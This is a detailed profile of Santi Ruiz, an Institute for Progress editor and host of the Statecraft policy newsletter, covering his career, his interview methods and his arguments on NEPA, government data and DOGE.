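# Santi Ruiz: Editor at the Institute for Progress and Host of Statecraft

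## Who is Santi Ruiz, and how did he come to the Institute for Progress?

Santi Ruiz is an American editor and interviewer at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Since 2023 he has run Statecraft, a free newsletter and podcast in which people who have worked in or around government explain how they got a particular thing done.

People who follow US technology policy read him largely for his guests. According to the episode notes in Play Podcasts' *Statecraft*, his 2025 guests included Dean Ball, the principal author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan; Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; and three founding members of the Commerce Department office that had $39 billion to give out for semiconductor manufacturing. In January 2026, Ruiz told readers that the newsletter was a few hundred short of 30,000 subscribers,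 up from about 10,000 a little over a year earlier (Statecraft, 2026). He said its readership in Congress and the executive branch had also grown, but declined to give details.

IFP, his employer, works on innovation policy, meaning the laws, budgets and agency rules that affect how quickly a country does research and builds things. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded it. Its *Team* page lists five areas of work: high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure, emerging technology and "metascience", the study of how science itself is funded and organized. Its money comes from foundations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Arnold Ventures, and it takes none from corporations or foreign governments. IFP judges itself by what it calls counterfactual policy impact, meaning policy changes that would not have happened without it. That standard shapes an editor's job there, because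 a report counts for little if no official acts on it, even if thousands of people read it.

State capacity is the theme that connects all five areas and the reason Statecraft exists. On Statecraft's welcome page, Ruiz defines it as "the government's ability to do the things it sets out to do," which is separate from what a government ought to do. A legislature can approve and fund a project that still doesn't get built. Ruiz's examples include the botched launch of the Obamacare website, years-long visa backlogs, and California's failure to build high-speed rail. He notes that liberals and conservatives both think this ability has declined but disagree about the remedy, with some wanting more funding and others fewer regulations.

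### Before IFP

The sources give very few dates for Ruiz's early career. He studied political science at the University of Chicago, according to the short biography in Free Beacon's *Santi Ruiz*, which gives no graduation year. The other details come from two versions of his staff biography at IFP, each a few sentences long.

IFP's earlier biography of Ruiz, from 2024, lists three jobs without giving their order. He tracked civilian casualties from airstrikes for Airwars, a nonprofit that collects and checks local reports of people killed or hurt in air campaigns. Happenstance's *Santi Ruiz*, a machine-generated profile, describes him as researching Syria there, which is plausible but not confirmed by a firmer source. He also worked on the media relations team at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a long-established center-right think tank in Washington, and started a news outlet about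 agriculture that neither biography names.

The first of Ruiz's jobs that can be dated from his stories was at the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, where he was a staff reporter on science and technology policy. Most of the ten headlines on his author page concern events of August 2021, and several are about the Taliban, who took Kabul that month. He reported that Taliban leaders had used Twitter and WhatsApp to help capture the city, and then that Twitter was automatically recommending Taliban accounts to users. A later story covered the Taliban's shutdown of the internet in a province that was still resisting them.

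He also wrote about China. One Free Beacon story covered a Senate bill to stop American companies from using Chinese forced labor, and included the detail that Apple had spent $90,000 lobbying against a past version. Another covered Apple's plan to detect child sexual abuse images. Experts told him the tool was less accurate than Apple had advertised, and critics worried that authoritarian governments could use it against dissidents. None of the ten headlines is about AI, but they cover only a few weeks of work, so they are poor evidence of what else he followed at the time. Still, his beat was recognizably the one he has now, how technology companies and governments interact, though he covered it then as daily news.

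Ruiz was also executive director of Interact, which IFP describes as a global community of technologists. According to both of IFP's biographies, he worked at Interact and the Free Beacon before joining the think tank, but neither makes clear which came first. He has also written on the side, including Regress Studies, a newsletter of essays about the past. In 2024 IFP listed *National Review* and *The American Conservative* among the outlets that had featured his work. By May 2026 it had added the *New York Times* and *Commonplace*, the magazine of the conservative think tank American Compass.

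### An editor's work

IFP does not say when Ruiz joined. The earliest piece under his name on its site is an essay from August 17, 2023, on clean energy and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He may have joined before then.

IFP credits him with one other piece, an April 2025 report on gaps in federal data. An editor's work mostly appears under other people's names, and Ruiz has described one such case, so his two bylines in nearly three years are less surprising than they would be for a policy fellow.

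It concerned research overhead, the money universities receive on top of federal grants for "indirect costs" such as lab space and shared equipment. A university might receive another $500,000 when one of its scientists wins a million-dollar grant. Early in 2025 the Trump administration proposed capping these payments at 15 percent of a grant's direct costs. Pierre Azoulay of MIT, Dan Gross of Duke and Bhaven Sampat of Johns Hopkins had assembled data on more than 350 research institutions, and Ruiz worked with them to rewrite their study as a policy brief for non-economists. They had found that universities often negotiate rates above 50 or 60 percent but actually receive much less because of caps and exclusions. The proposed cut would also fall hardest on the institutions whose research most often leads to new drugs and commercial breakthroughs. In December 2025, according to Play Podcasts'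 copy of the notes, Ruiz had Azoulay and Gross on Statecraft to discuss it.

The example is a good guide to what IFP wants from its editors. The economists had a finding that was useful in an ongoing fight in Washington. While the question was still undecided, an editor had to get that finding to people who would never read an economics paper.

### The techno-industrial policy playbook

Ruiz's largest editing credit is *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, a book of proposals for rebuilding American industry and research. IFP published it in May 2025 with three partners: American Compass, the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The title page lists eight editors, with Kelvin Yu of the Foundation for American Innovation first, Ruiz second and Watney among the other six. Ruiz wrote none of the chapters.

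Ruiz announced the book in Statecraft, saying it had taken six months and contained 27 policies under three headings: frontier science and technology, industrial power, and national security. He acknowledged strains in the coalition. IFP tends to criticize tariffs and American Compass tends to favor them, so the partners looked for steps that both sides could accept.

He also picked out his favorites:

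- Watney proposed "X-Labs", 20 independent research institutions that the government would choose by competition. Each would get $10 million to $50 million a year, reallocated from existing science budgets. At present federal science agencies mostly give grants to universities and other established academic bodies, and Watney argued that some problems suit neither universities nor private markets.
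- Sophia Brown-Heidenreich and Remco Zwetsloot wrote on federal hiring of technology specialists, including pooled hiring, in which several agencies recruit from one shared set of vetted applicants.
- Tao Burga, a technology fellow at IFP, wrote on export controls for AI chips. As Ruiz summarized it, the government could use mostly existing hardware to work out where an advanced chip physically is. It could then let a country keep buying chips only so long as they did not end up in China.

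Two more chapters deal directly with AI. In one, Tim Fist, who directs IFP's work on emerging technology, proposed "special compute zones" for building AI data centers. In the other, Tim Hwang and Joshua Levine wrote about access to foreign data. In the foreword, Yu blames the country's industrial decline partly on "insufficient state capacity", the same diagnosis Ruiz starts from in his newsletter.

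Ruiz wrote that the United States should match Beijing's seriousness without copying its methods. The foreword rules out imitating intellectual property theft and forced technology transfer. Ruiz, who had covered the Senate's forced-labor bill as a reporter, said he would add slave labor to the list.

The editors seem to have intended the book for Congress, since they had the first print run hand-delivered to every congressional office on launch day. The following month, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, spoke at an event to celebrate it, according to FAI's *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook Launch* (2025). IFP's own standard of success raises the question of how many of the 27 proposals the government would have taken up anyway. Because the book had four publishers, that question is hard to answer for any one of them, let alone for one editor.

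On the day the launch copies went out, Ruiz gave an interview to TBPN, a technology talk show. The headline of a machine-made summary, TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress co-founder on R&D reform, replication crisis* (2025), wrongly calls him a co-founder of IFP, and the error is still online. IFP names only Stapp and Watney as founders.

### Hiring an editor, and his own title

In January 2026, Ruiz was recruiting an editor. IFP's job advertisement, *Editor*, said the person hired would report to "our Editorial Director, Santi Ruiz." About 70 percent of the job was editing op-eds, economics papers, slide decks, policy memos, and newsletters. Another 20 percent was improving the process for turning drafts into finished pieces, and the rest was new projects. IFP wanted someone who didn't mind asking dumb questions and would push back against experts who knew far more than they did. A professional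 background in policy was optional, though familiarity with AI or biotechnology policy was a plus. Applicants had to be comfortable using large language models.

Ruiz put it more personally in Statecraft, writing that he wanted someone who "loves the written word" and who could hold a sometimes adversarial position while remaining "a joy to work with." The new editor would have to understand very different audiences, from the general public through subject experts to "a specific person in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building", beside the White House, where much of the president's staff works. A think tank, unlike a magazine, has reason to write for that one person, since a single official with authority over a rule can matter more than a large readership. Ruiz also said the job would have little to do with Statecraft. His editorial team served the rest of IFP, and he was then running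 it alongside an almost weekly interview series.

That arrangement may not have lasted. By spring 2026 IFP was advertising for an Editorial Director, the title it had given Ruiz in January, with applications due by April 12. The advertisement, *Editorial Director*, describes a full-time manager in Washington who would lead two editors and a creative strategist, report to IFP's co-chief executives and earn at least $175,000. It does not mention Ruiz or explain why the post was open. In May IFP listed him as Senior Editor, the same title as two years before.

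He most likely led the editorial team at the start of 2026, then gave up the post in the spring and returned to his former title. But IFP may never have updated the title in his biography when it promoted him, in which case the May 2026 entry is weaker evidence than it seems. Neither he nor IFP appears to have explained the discrepancy publicly. Happenstance calls him Editorial Director but gives no date. Reletter's *Statecraft*, a newsletter directory's entry from November 2026, lists him as Senior Editor, but it seems to repeat the tag on his newsletter profile, which already read Senior Editor in January, when IFP was calling him Editorial Director. The last title IFP is known to have given him is Senior Editor, in May 2026.

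The organization's leadership also changed that year, when Watney left to become the first managing director of public policy at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Ruiz interviewed him for Statecraft in the fall and introduced him as "my old boss." The phrase fits Watney's departure and isn't evidence that Ruiz had left too. Statecraft was still coming out that November, and Reletter counted 131 issues.

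## How did Statecraft begin, and how are its interviews made?

Statecraft began on August 29, 2023, with a letter to readers from Ruiz and Jake Leffew, a communications professional who had worked at Schmidt Futures, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropic venture. In *Introducing Statecraft*, Ruiz and Leffew (2023) promised an interview every two weeks with "policy entrepreneurs", people who have worked on a policy area for years and know how to get something done in a large bureaucracy. Early subjects would include removing weapons-grade uranium from post-Soviet states and fixing a federal website.

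They also asked readers to suggest guests. A good guest had worked on an important but neglected problem, alongside the people who had to carry out the solution. He or she could also reasonably claim ownership of a policy and knew something useful about it that wasn't yet public.

The letter named two backers, IFP and the Policy Entrepreneurs Network. Statecraft's later welcome page mentions only IFP, whose support keeps the newsletter free. Ruiz has the only byline on the posts from the winter of 2025–26.

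Ruiz has given two accounts of where the idea for Statecraft came from. In the first-anniversary edition, in late August 2024, he thanked a friend called "Parth" for suggesting it. In an early 2025 introduction to Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, he wrote that Tom Kalil "gave me the idea for this newsletter back in 2023." He credited Kalil again that September. Kalil had been deputy director for policy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) under President Obama. OSTP advises the president but has little formal power over other agencies, so its staff have to rely on persuasion. According to Ruiz, Kalil also first suggested "exit interviews", conversations with officials who have just left government and can speak freely.

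The two accounts can probably both be true. After leaving government, Kalil worked at Schmidt Futures, and he now runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors. His chief of staff there, Parth Ahya, spent three years at Schmidt Futures, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Parth Ahya*. Ahya is also a fellow of Interact, which Ruiz once directed. If he is the Parth whom Ruiz thanked, the idea may have started with Kalil and reached Ruiz through Ahya. Ruiz called his friend's suggestion the "proximate cause", which leaves room for an earlier one. But he gave only a first name, so identifying the friend as Ahya is a guess.

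*Policy Entrepreneurship*, from Kalil's organization Renaissance Philanthropy, credits the launch of Statecraft to the Policy Entrepreneurs Network and IFP. It presents the newsletter to donors as a way to record what officials learn on the job, and explains that many of them are too busy to write any of it down.

### Why record procedure?

Ruiz explained his reasoning in the anniversary edition, in which he was interviewed by his friend Daniel Golliher, who runs a New York civics school called Maximum New York. Ruiz said that people can learn some skills only by shadowing someone at work, but that much of what policymakers know can be written down. For example, an official who wants her own agency to act needs to know whom to write to, what to say and what the law permits.

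Political reporters mostly cover what Ruiz called the "horse race" of what the president is saying and what Senate leaders are thinking. Trade publications explain procedure, but for one industry at a time and often behind a paywall. Officials who never face an election also have less reason to tell their own stories.

Ruiz's best example is Other Transaction Authority, a flexible way of buying that some federal agencies use heavily. Other agencies have the same authority but stick with slower, more arcane processes. Ruiz said many officials who could use it don't know they have it. They can therefore learn about it from an interview and start using it without a new law.

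He also thinks most people have a roughly correct picture of how a bill passes, but that their picture of how an agency writes a rule is "totally off." Outsiders can still influence agencies. In Statecraft's coverage of organ donation, a small group of campaigners pushed for Senate oversight hearings. The hearings did not change any rules by themselves, but Ruiz said they did a great deal to get reform moving.

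### From a name to a transcript

At first Ruiz drew up long lists of names by going through the contacts of his IFP colleagues, people he knew from conservative media, and veterans of Obama's OSTP. He then asked almost everyone he spoke to for three more names. He ruled out many candidates after checking whether they had a good story and were able and willing to tell it. Each prominent guest made the next one easier to get, because he could mention the last one in his email. Sometimes he asked for help online. After two email addresses for Matthew Meselson, then 93, failed, Ruiz posted a request on Twitter and was writing to Meselson ten minutes later. By January 2026, Ruiz told Statecraft readers, he had a list of about 400 people he wanted to interview.

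Ruiz asks for an hour with a guest whose story he already knows. If he isn't sure what to focus on, he first asks for 15 minutes to work that out. Serving officials may need permission from their press office, which can add months and often means submitting questions in advance.

He then reads, looking for what the guest has already said in public so that he doesn't repeat it, and collects possible questions in a document, sorted by category. He deliberately prepares more questions than he needs. He says preparation matters most with middling guests, because the best storytellers are good without it and it doesn't help with guests who won't talk.

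Editing takes the longest and can fill a full day. An hour of conversation produces about 12,000 words once the "ums" are gone, and Ruiz cuts that to about 6,000, sometimes with help from editorial assistants. If the second half of a conversation repeats the first, or the guest is especially good, he may record again. The interviews are on the record, but he usually lets guests see the edited text before he publishes it.

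### The first interview

Statecraft's first guest was Mark Dybul, a physician who helped design PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, and ran it from 2006 until George W. Bush left office. Ruiz knew little about the program beyond its reputation, but he could work from published oral histories. Metacast's *How to Save Twenty Million Lives* (2023) dates the interview to August 30, the day after the launch letter.

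In *How to Save Twenty Million Lives*, Statecraft's interview about PEPFAR, Ruiz asks how Dybul got the assignment, where the cost estimates came from, and why the money went to one department rather than another. He hardly asks whether the program was a good idea.

The most instructive part is the answer on costs. The only published estimate at the time, from the World Bank, was about $1,500 per patient. Dybul's team found that this covered only brand-name drugs, not clinics, staff or transport. Generic drugs cost about $300. For everything else, the team used the budgets of two programs already treating people in Uganda. One ran small clinics staffed mainly by nurses, which cost $50,000 to $70,000 each to build. The other sent trained community workers to patients' homes by motor scooter. From those figures, the team settled on an average of $1,200 per person per year, which led to a total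 of $15 billion.

The plan was nearly abandoned when someone told the White House that Botswana's program had only 200 people in treatment after two years. Dybul replied that any health program grows slowly while it builds clinics and supply chains, then quickly once they exist. Ruiz asked him where that instinct came from. Looking back, Dybul admitted that "we might have given the White House more confidence than was valid."

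Bush had insisted on keeping the plan secret from most of the government, because he thought the usual rounds of comment among agencies would kill it. Once it was public, the agencies fought over the money. Dybul's team wanted one office to control the funds, and chose the State Department partly because it didn't normally run such programs and so wouldn't try to take this one over. The US ambassador in each country would coordinate the agencies. This coordination was needed, since Dybul had found two American agencies running HIV prevention programs in the same Ugandan village without knowing about each other.

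The fighting went on for about six months, until Bush called the agency heads to the Oval Office. He gave the seat beside him, normally reserved for the most senior guest, to the lowest-ranking person there, PEPFAR's coordinator Randy Tobias. Then he told the cabinet secretaries on the couch to do what Tobias said. Dybul later mentioned that he had used his own access to the president "three, four times." Ruiz asked whether that meant threatening to go to the president, and Dybul said he had actually gone.

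Dybul also said he constantly briefed congressional staff from both parties, including on what was going wrong, though officials elsewhere told him to stop. He said Congress never earmarked PEPFAR's money, meaning it never reserved part of the budget for purposes it chose.

All this is close to what the launch letter promised, and a reader running a very different program could borrow from it. But Dybul is describing his own success, and when he says the US Agency for International Development was furious at losing control of the money, nobody from the agency is there to reply. One set of figures also looks wrong. He says treatment cost about $6,000 per person for the first six months, then fell to "$600-1000 a month". But $6,000 over six months is already $1,000 a month, and even the lower figure is six times the average on which he had based the budget. He probably meant a year. Ruiz doesn't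 query the figure, which is still in the published text.

Statecraft credited PEPFAR with saving at least 20 million lives. By late 2024 the State Department put the number at 26 million, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). The program's future became less certain in June 2025, when the Trump White House asked Congress to take back hundreds of millions of dollars already approved for global programs to control HIV/AIDS.

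### What guests hold back

Some guests agree to talk only if they have full control over the text. Ruiz told Golliher that a few of them give "a great juicy interview" and then cut the best parts, so the published version sometimes differs greatly from what he recorded. He defends the arrangement by saying that these guests might not have talked at all if he had given them less control. That is reasonable, but readers can't tell which interviews lost the most.

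In Ruiz's experience, elected officials and mid-career people who hope to return to government make poor guests because they have political capital to protect. The exit interview was meant to avoid this problem, but Statecraft now also interviews academics, elected politicians and serving officials.

His October 2025 interview with OSTP's current director, Michael Kratsios, shows the drawback. Statecraft (2025) noted that the topics Kratsios could discuss were limited and that the White House had not yet cleared the full video. Ruiz asked how OSTP could carry out the administration's AI Action Plan without the powers of a department. Kratsios suggested there was "a slight misunderstanding." Ruiz added a note to the transcript saying he wasn't sure what the misunderstanding was.

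He pushes back on guests. When he interviewed Russ Vought, who ran the White House budget office in Trump's first term, Ruiz put critics' objections to him directly, reasoning that people have strong and well-rehearsed feelings about the charges they hear most. Still, in 2024 he said he needed to get better at challenging claims on the spot. By January 2026 he had also concluded that individual interviews can turn up new facts but are "not the ideal mode for digging up a full story." He wrote that he would need several voices and more time for that.

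### Growth, and a slower 2026

Statecraft went from two interviews a month to three and then, by August 2024, to one a week. By then it had more than 10,000 subscribers, without paid advertising. Ruiz had asked "everybody and their mother" to promote the launch. He found that publishing more often helped Statecraft grow, as did links from the blog Marginal Revolution and the forum Hacker News. Interviews about DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and similar bodies drew about twice as many readers as the others. Ruiz had more of these interviews on the way and joked that he might be giving in to his audience.

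By mid-January 2026, Statecraft had published 109 episodes and had nearly 30,000 subscribers. The episode count almost certainly includes posts that weren't interviews. Statecraft's *Sitemap* (2024) lists 51 posts for that year and Statecraft's *Sitemap* (2025) lists another 46, including roundups, a gift guide and Ruiz's own essays. Of the three posts that Statecraft showed as its most popular in early 2026, two were his essays on DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to cut federal staff and spending, and the third was an interview about how to stage a coup.

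Statecraft came out almost every week until March 12, 2026, and then the podcast stopped for about two months. Ruiz had planned to be on leave from late February and had recorded episodes in advance to cover it, so the leave may explain some of the gap. In May, Play Podcasts listed 74 audio episodes, only eight of them from 2026, compared with 38 in all of 2025. By November 12, an Austrian podcast directory listed 82, which makes 16 for the year to that date. The written newsletter also slowed, to about two issues a month. Reletter's November total was 131 issues, only 22 more than Ruiz's January figure. Reletter's free listing gives no subscriber number, and the January subscriber number appears to be the latest that Ruiz has published.

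Ruiz planned two experiments for 2026. One was video, with more news to come in the summer, and the other was longer episodes that would take more investigation and production. There is little evidence of either so far. A January "mega-episode" on Trump's economic policy had three guests, but it was a conversation. In November he interviewed Anna Giaritelli, who covers immigration for the *Washington Examiner*, about how Kristi Noem lost the Department of Homeland Security, but Giaritelli had done the investigating. No list of episode titles has been found for the period between April and August, so either format could have appeared then.

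### Who acts on it?

Ruiz himself claims that Statecraft's readership in government is growing and described its real-world impact for 2025 as "substantial". Most of the outside evidence shows attention more than influence. Two months after the launch, The Dynamist's *When Washington Works w/ Santi Ruiz* (2023) featured him as Statecraft's "co-creator". American Compass invited him onto its podcast before Trump's second inauguration to discuss government efficiency, and referred listeners to his interview on defense procurement. The *Washington Post* cited his conversation with Randy Clarke, the head of Washington's Metro, in an article about free buses in Kansas City, according to the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026).

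The best evidence that an official used any of this comes from Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at OSTP in 2025. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said he had sought advice from "people like you" on how to be effective there. One of Ruiz's former guests had told him to visit the agencies he would work with most in person, which he found "enormously useful." Ball is a friend of Ruiz's and was speaking on Ruiz's show. He also got the advice in a private conversation, so his account is better evidence of the value of the people Ruiz has gathered around the series than of the published interviews.

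## What does Ruiz argue about why government fails to act?

When Ruiz launched Statecraft, he promised not to use it to judge between liberal and conservative remedies for weak government. He still asks mostly about procedure in the interviews. But he takes sides in his own essays, though rarely along party lines.

Ruiz's central claim, which he put most plainly to Statecraft readers in October 2025, is that if people want federal officials to behave less like bureaucrats, they should get rid of the rules that require officials to behave that way. Cutting staff may be worth doing for other reasons, but he doesn't expect it to improve efficiency, because he doesn't think the government's problem is too many employees. He is just as doubtful about reforms that add constraints.

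Ruiz credits Jennifer Pahlka with helping him understand why government fails to act. Pahlka worked on technology in the Obama administration and wrote *Recoding America*, which he says has shaped his generation of policy thinkers. She has been on Statecraft more often than any other guest.

In the same post, Ruiz told readers he would serve on the board of Pahlka's new Recoding America Fund, which plans to spend $120 million over six years on state capacity. The fund hadn't raised all of that money when it launched, and FedScoop, which covers federal technology, described $120 million as its fundraising goal. The Packard Foundation's *Digital Harbor Foundation Inc* page lists two grants for the fund in 2025, $150,000 for planning and another $500,000. The fund's chief executive, Anne Healy, is a former career civil servant who co-founded the first Office of the Chief Economist at the US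 Agency for International Development (USAID), according to the Center for Global Development. Ruiz therefore helps govern an organization built around the argument he makes in his newsletter.

### NEPA and clean energy

Ruiz made an early version of the argument in August 2023, twelve days before Statecraft began. He and Aidan Mackenzie wrote a guest post for Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the federal environmental review law. They were responding to Jamie Pleune, a legal scholar who had defended the law in a brief for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Defenders such as Pleune held that NEPA's delays were fairly minor and put more of the blame on understaffed agencies and the difficulty of building power lines across state borders.

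Pleune had used records from the US Forest Service, where the median environmental impact statement, the most demanding kind of review, took 2.8 years. In *No, NEPA Really Is a Problem for Clean Energy*, Mackenzie and Ruiz replied that the Forest Service had completed only two of the 90 such statements for clean energy projects over thirteen years. A 2020 White House survey had found an average of 4.5 years across all agencies. Part of that gap exists because a few very long reviews raise an average but barely affect a median. It is fairer to compare averages, and the Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service, averaged 3.31 years, still more than a year below the figure for all agencies. Mackenzie and Ruiz preferred averages because, they said, the slowest reviews tend to be for the most important projects.

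Mackenzie and Ruiz also disputed what counts as a review. About 95 percent of NEPA decisions are "categorical exclusions", a shortcut for actions with no significant environmental effect, and defenders cite this as evidence that the burden is light. The two replied that a 1974 court decision had stretched the law to cover almost everything an agency does, including paying its staff. They estimated that agencies issue about 230,000 exclusions and do about 12,000 substantial reviews a year. The first number is shaky, because two other research teams they cite in a footnote put the total of all NEPA decisions at about 51,000 and 145,000 a year.

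Lawsuits raise the same problem. Pleune cited an estimate that only 0.22 percent of NEPA decisions end up in court. Mackenzie and Ruiz set aside the trivial decisions and calculated that opponents challenge between a quarter and a third of final impact statements. They started with about 115 NEPA lawsuits a year, assumed that 41 to 62 percent concerned an impact statement, and divided by the roughly 200 statements agencies finish each year. If two groups sue over the same statement, this method counts it twice, so the true share may be lower.

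Even a lower share could support their argument, though, because that argument depends on the fear of lawsuits as much as on the lawsuits themselves. Agencies try to write reviews that no court will find fault with. The average impact statement has grown from a handful of pages in the early 1970s to 1,626 pages, including appendices.

Their fourth and last argument was that NEPA would hurt clean energy more in the future. They called the law "a tax on building new things," and most of what a clean energy system needs has yet to be built, while much of the infrastructure for fossil fuels already exists. In 2021, 42 percent of the Department of Energy's active reviews were for clean energy and 15 percent were for fossil fuels. Using the 2009 stimulus as a guide, Mackenzie and Ruiz expected $540 billion in planned federal spending to require about 10,000 substantial reviews.

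Their answer on staffing was brief, but it is closest to what Ruiz argues now. They said agencies were overstretched largely because procedures had grown while staffing hadn't kept up, so reformers should first make sure employees could use their time well. They gave no figures comparing the effects of hiring more reviewers and simplifying reviews. The essay makes a good case that the process is slow, but it doesn't show that staffing matters less than the law.

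Environmental groups still reject the diagnosis. NRDC's *Renewable Energy and Environmental Protection Is Not an Either/Or* calls NEPA an "easy scapegoat for a complex set of problems." NRDC's *How to Build an Affordable Energy Future* is a more conciliatory response to *Abundance*, a book in which Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson make a similar case against environmental reviews. NRDC agrees that the criticism should prompt self-reflection among environmentalists, but says that it oversimplifies what is holding clean energy back.

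Mackenzie and Ruiz had conceded some of this, noting that lines between regions take ten years on average to site and connect. Their count of ninety impact statements in thirteen years, about seven a year, could also support the other side, because it might mean that few clean energy projects ever face the heaviest review. They would answer that developers avoid that review by shrinking their projects or never proposing them, but they also acknowledged that nobody can measure the loss from projects that were never built.

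A year later, the Institute for Progress's *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* (2024) called the data on the question sparse. Resources for the Future's *Obstacles to Energy Infrastructure* (2025) noted that the Trump administration has since taken several steps to reduce the role of NEPA reviews. The results may eventually provide better evidence than either side had in 2023.

### Bad data

The NEPA dispute is so hard to settle partly because no one keeps a central record of the reviews. In *Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), Ruiz and his Institute for Progress (IFP) colleague Matt Esche proposed a database of review times and lawsuits. *Commonplace* published the essay on January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, and IFP reposted it in April. Ruiz and Esche wrote partly for DOGE's supporters, whom they called "lovers of grand reform proposals", and wanted them to pay attention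 to something duller.

Their best example is an online portal that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) built so veterans could enroll in benefits. Only eight people used it. It worked only in Internet Explorer with particular Adobe software installed, which is how the VA had set up its employees' computers. Nobody had tested it with veterans because the agency believed it wasn't allowed to ask them under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress had passed to spare Americans from filling out forms.

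The example supports Ruiz's argument about rules, but the VA may have been wrong to believe that it couldn't legally test the portal. If so, the agency needed someone who knew what the law allowed as much as it needed a new law. Ruiz has made the same point about purchasing powers that officials don't know they have.

Other examples concern information that the government has lost or never had:

- In 2021 the FBI moved to a more detailed system for crime statistics, and police departments covering more than a third of the country failed to submit data.
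- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to collect data on all marriages and divorces, but stopped.
- The government let the New Immigrant Survey lapse, though Ruiz and Esche considered it the best single source on many characteristics of immigrants and their children.

Some of the remedies would mean more government work. Ruiz and Esche wanted an annual version of the federal survey on fertility and family life, which comes out every two to four years. They also relayed a proposal to make federal public-safety money depend on reporting crime data, which would be a new rule for police departments. They didn't estimate what any of it would cost. The essay makes clear that Ruiz wants to remove the rules that stop officials from learning whether a program works, not rules in general.

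Statecraft's *Ten Thoughts on Government Data*, a later essay on the same subject, is probably not by Ruiz. It was published under his account on March 5, 2026, and the Living Library's repost credits him as the author. But the writer describes spending more than a year on an IFP team building the OPT Observatory, a website about how international students enter the US workforce. Institute for Progress (2024) lists that site among the work of its high-skilled immigration team, which doesn't include Ruiz, so the author is most likely someone on that team.

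The essay, whoever wrote it, helps explain why the gaps last. Agencies build their databases to process individual cases, such as checking whether a student may work, not to count how many students are working. Few people use the data, so mistakes can go unnoticed for months. The author says that the government undercounted international students by 200,000 in 2024. The Niskanen Center's *ICE rewrites international student data without explanation* describes a similar problem. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had reported about 411,000 records for master's students in each month from August 2024 to March 2025, but later replaced those counts with figures between 504,000 and 568,000.

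### DOGE

DOGE was a harder test of Ruiz's views because it claimed to share his goals. In November 2024 he wrote in *The Free Press* that the next president should make it easier to fire bad civil servants and to hire good ones. On December 2 he discussed DOGE's prospects with Oren Cass of American Compass, in a conversation Statecraft later published as *What to Expect from DOGE*. They expected across-the-board cuts to go wrong because, under federal layoff rules, temporary staff and people hired under special authorities go first, while long-serving employees are protected.

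When Ruiz published Statecraft's *50 Thoughts on DOGE* on March 6, 2025, he thought much of this had happened. DOGE was firing probationary employees, who are new or recently promoted and have fewer rights of appeal. Many were the younger, more technically skilled people he most wanted to keep. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, lost about 15 of its roughly 500 staff. Ruiz thought at least a handful of them were among the best people for keeping advanced AI technology from China. DOGE had done nothing on hiring, and the administration was closing a fellowship that brought new graduates into government.

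He blamed the way DOGE measured success. Its staff concentrated on work they could count in jobs cut or dollars saved. Those figures are easy to announce but are a poor measure of whether an agency does its job better. Even the dollar figures were unreliable, since most of the largest claimed savings came from misread contract data or contracts that had already ended. DOGE also canceled long-running education studies that cost almost nothing and that no private organization could replace.

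Ruiz's harshest criticism was of the dismantling of USAID, which he called the one "truly egregious" move, rather than a merely foolish or badly executed one, because it halted lifesaving work. But he didn't treat the aid agencies as blameless. In 2024 he had put global health advocates in touch with Republican congressional staff, who wanted to know whether PEPFAR, the HIV program from his first interview, was funding abortions. The staff told him PEPFAR had refused for months to give them a list of the groups it paid. A government review later found that nurses paid with PEPFAR money had performed at least 21 abortions in Mozambique. Ruiz left it to readers to decide who was responsible for the aid cuts, but he thought the conflict had been building for a long time.

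He liked other parts of DOGE's work, including modernizing tax data and recruiting people such as Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia to fix specific systems. He also approved of DOGE ending contracts with politically aligned nonprofits and worrying the largest federal contractors. He rated his confidence in the whole essay as low to medium, and said it was too early to know whether DOGE would do more good than harm.

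Ruiz also acknowledged his own mistakes about DOGE. He had expected something like an advisory commission, and had relied too much on statements by Vivek Ramaswamy, its original co-leader, who wanted to cut regulations. After Ramaswamy left, DOGE focused on cutting spending, which was Elon Musk's interest.

The essay brought Ruiz a much larger audience. Later that month Ezra Klein interviewed him for New York Times Opinion's *What Is DOGE’s Real Goal?* and introduced him as someone to Klein's right who had started out with higher hopes for DOGE. IFP lists the *Times* among the outlets that have featured his work, probably because of this interview.

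Ruiz was more critical of himself in a shorter sequel on July 3. In March he had praised DOGE for bringing in "real technical talent", but now he wrote that he had "rather overrated the level of talent entering DOGE". He wrote that DOGE had brought in a few impressive people, but had underused many of them or given them the wrong goals. One Statecraft reader, apparently a federal employee, agreed with him that DOGE had increased bureaucracy, and said three new processes had added about ten hours of staff time to their week.

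### His critics on DOGE

Other readers thought Ruiz had been too generous all along. One wrote that plenty of people had seen the failure coming and that the situation had never been as unclear as Ruiz suggested. Don Moynihan, a public administration scholar, could credibly make the same complaint because he had warned just before the inauguration that DOGE would be a disaster. But in *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government*, he admits that he too had wanted an idealized version of DOGE to succeed.

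A more serious criticism is that efficiency was the wrong test. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* describes the firings as a way for the president to shut down agencies that Congress created, without asking Congress to change the law. One of Ruiz's readers similarly asked him to set aside whether each decision was good policy and consider whether it was legal. Ruiz had addressed the issue in March, when he doubted that the Supreme Court would fully accept a presidential power to withhold money Congress had approved, and asked how the parties could agree on a budget if the president might cancel half the bargain. But he raised this near the end of a long essay, after dozens of points about how well DOGE was doing its work.

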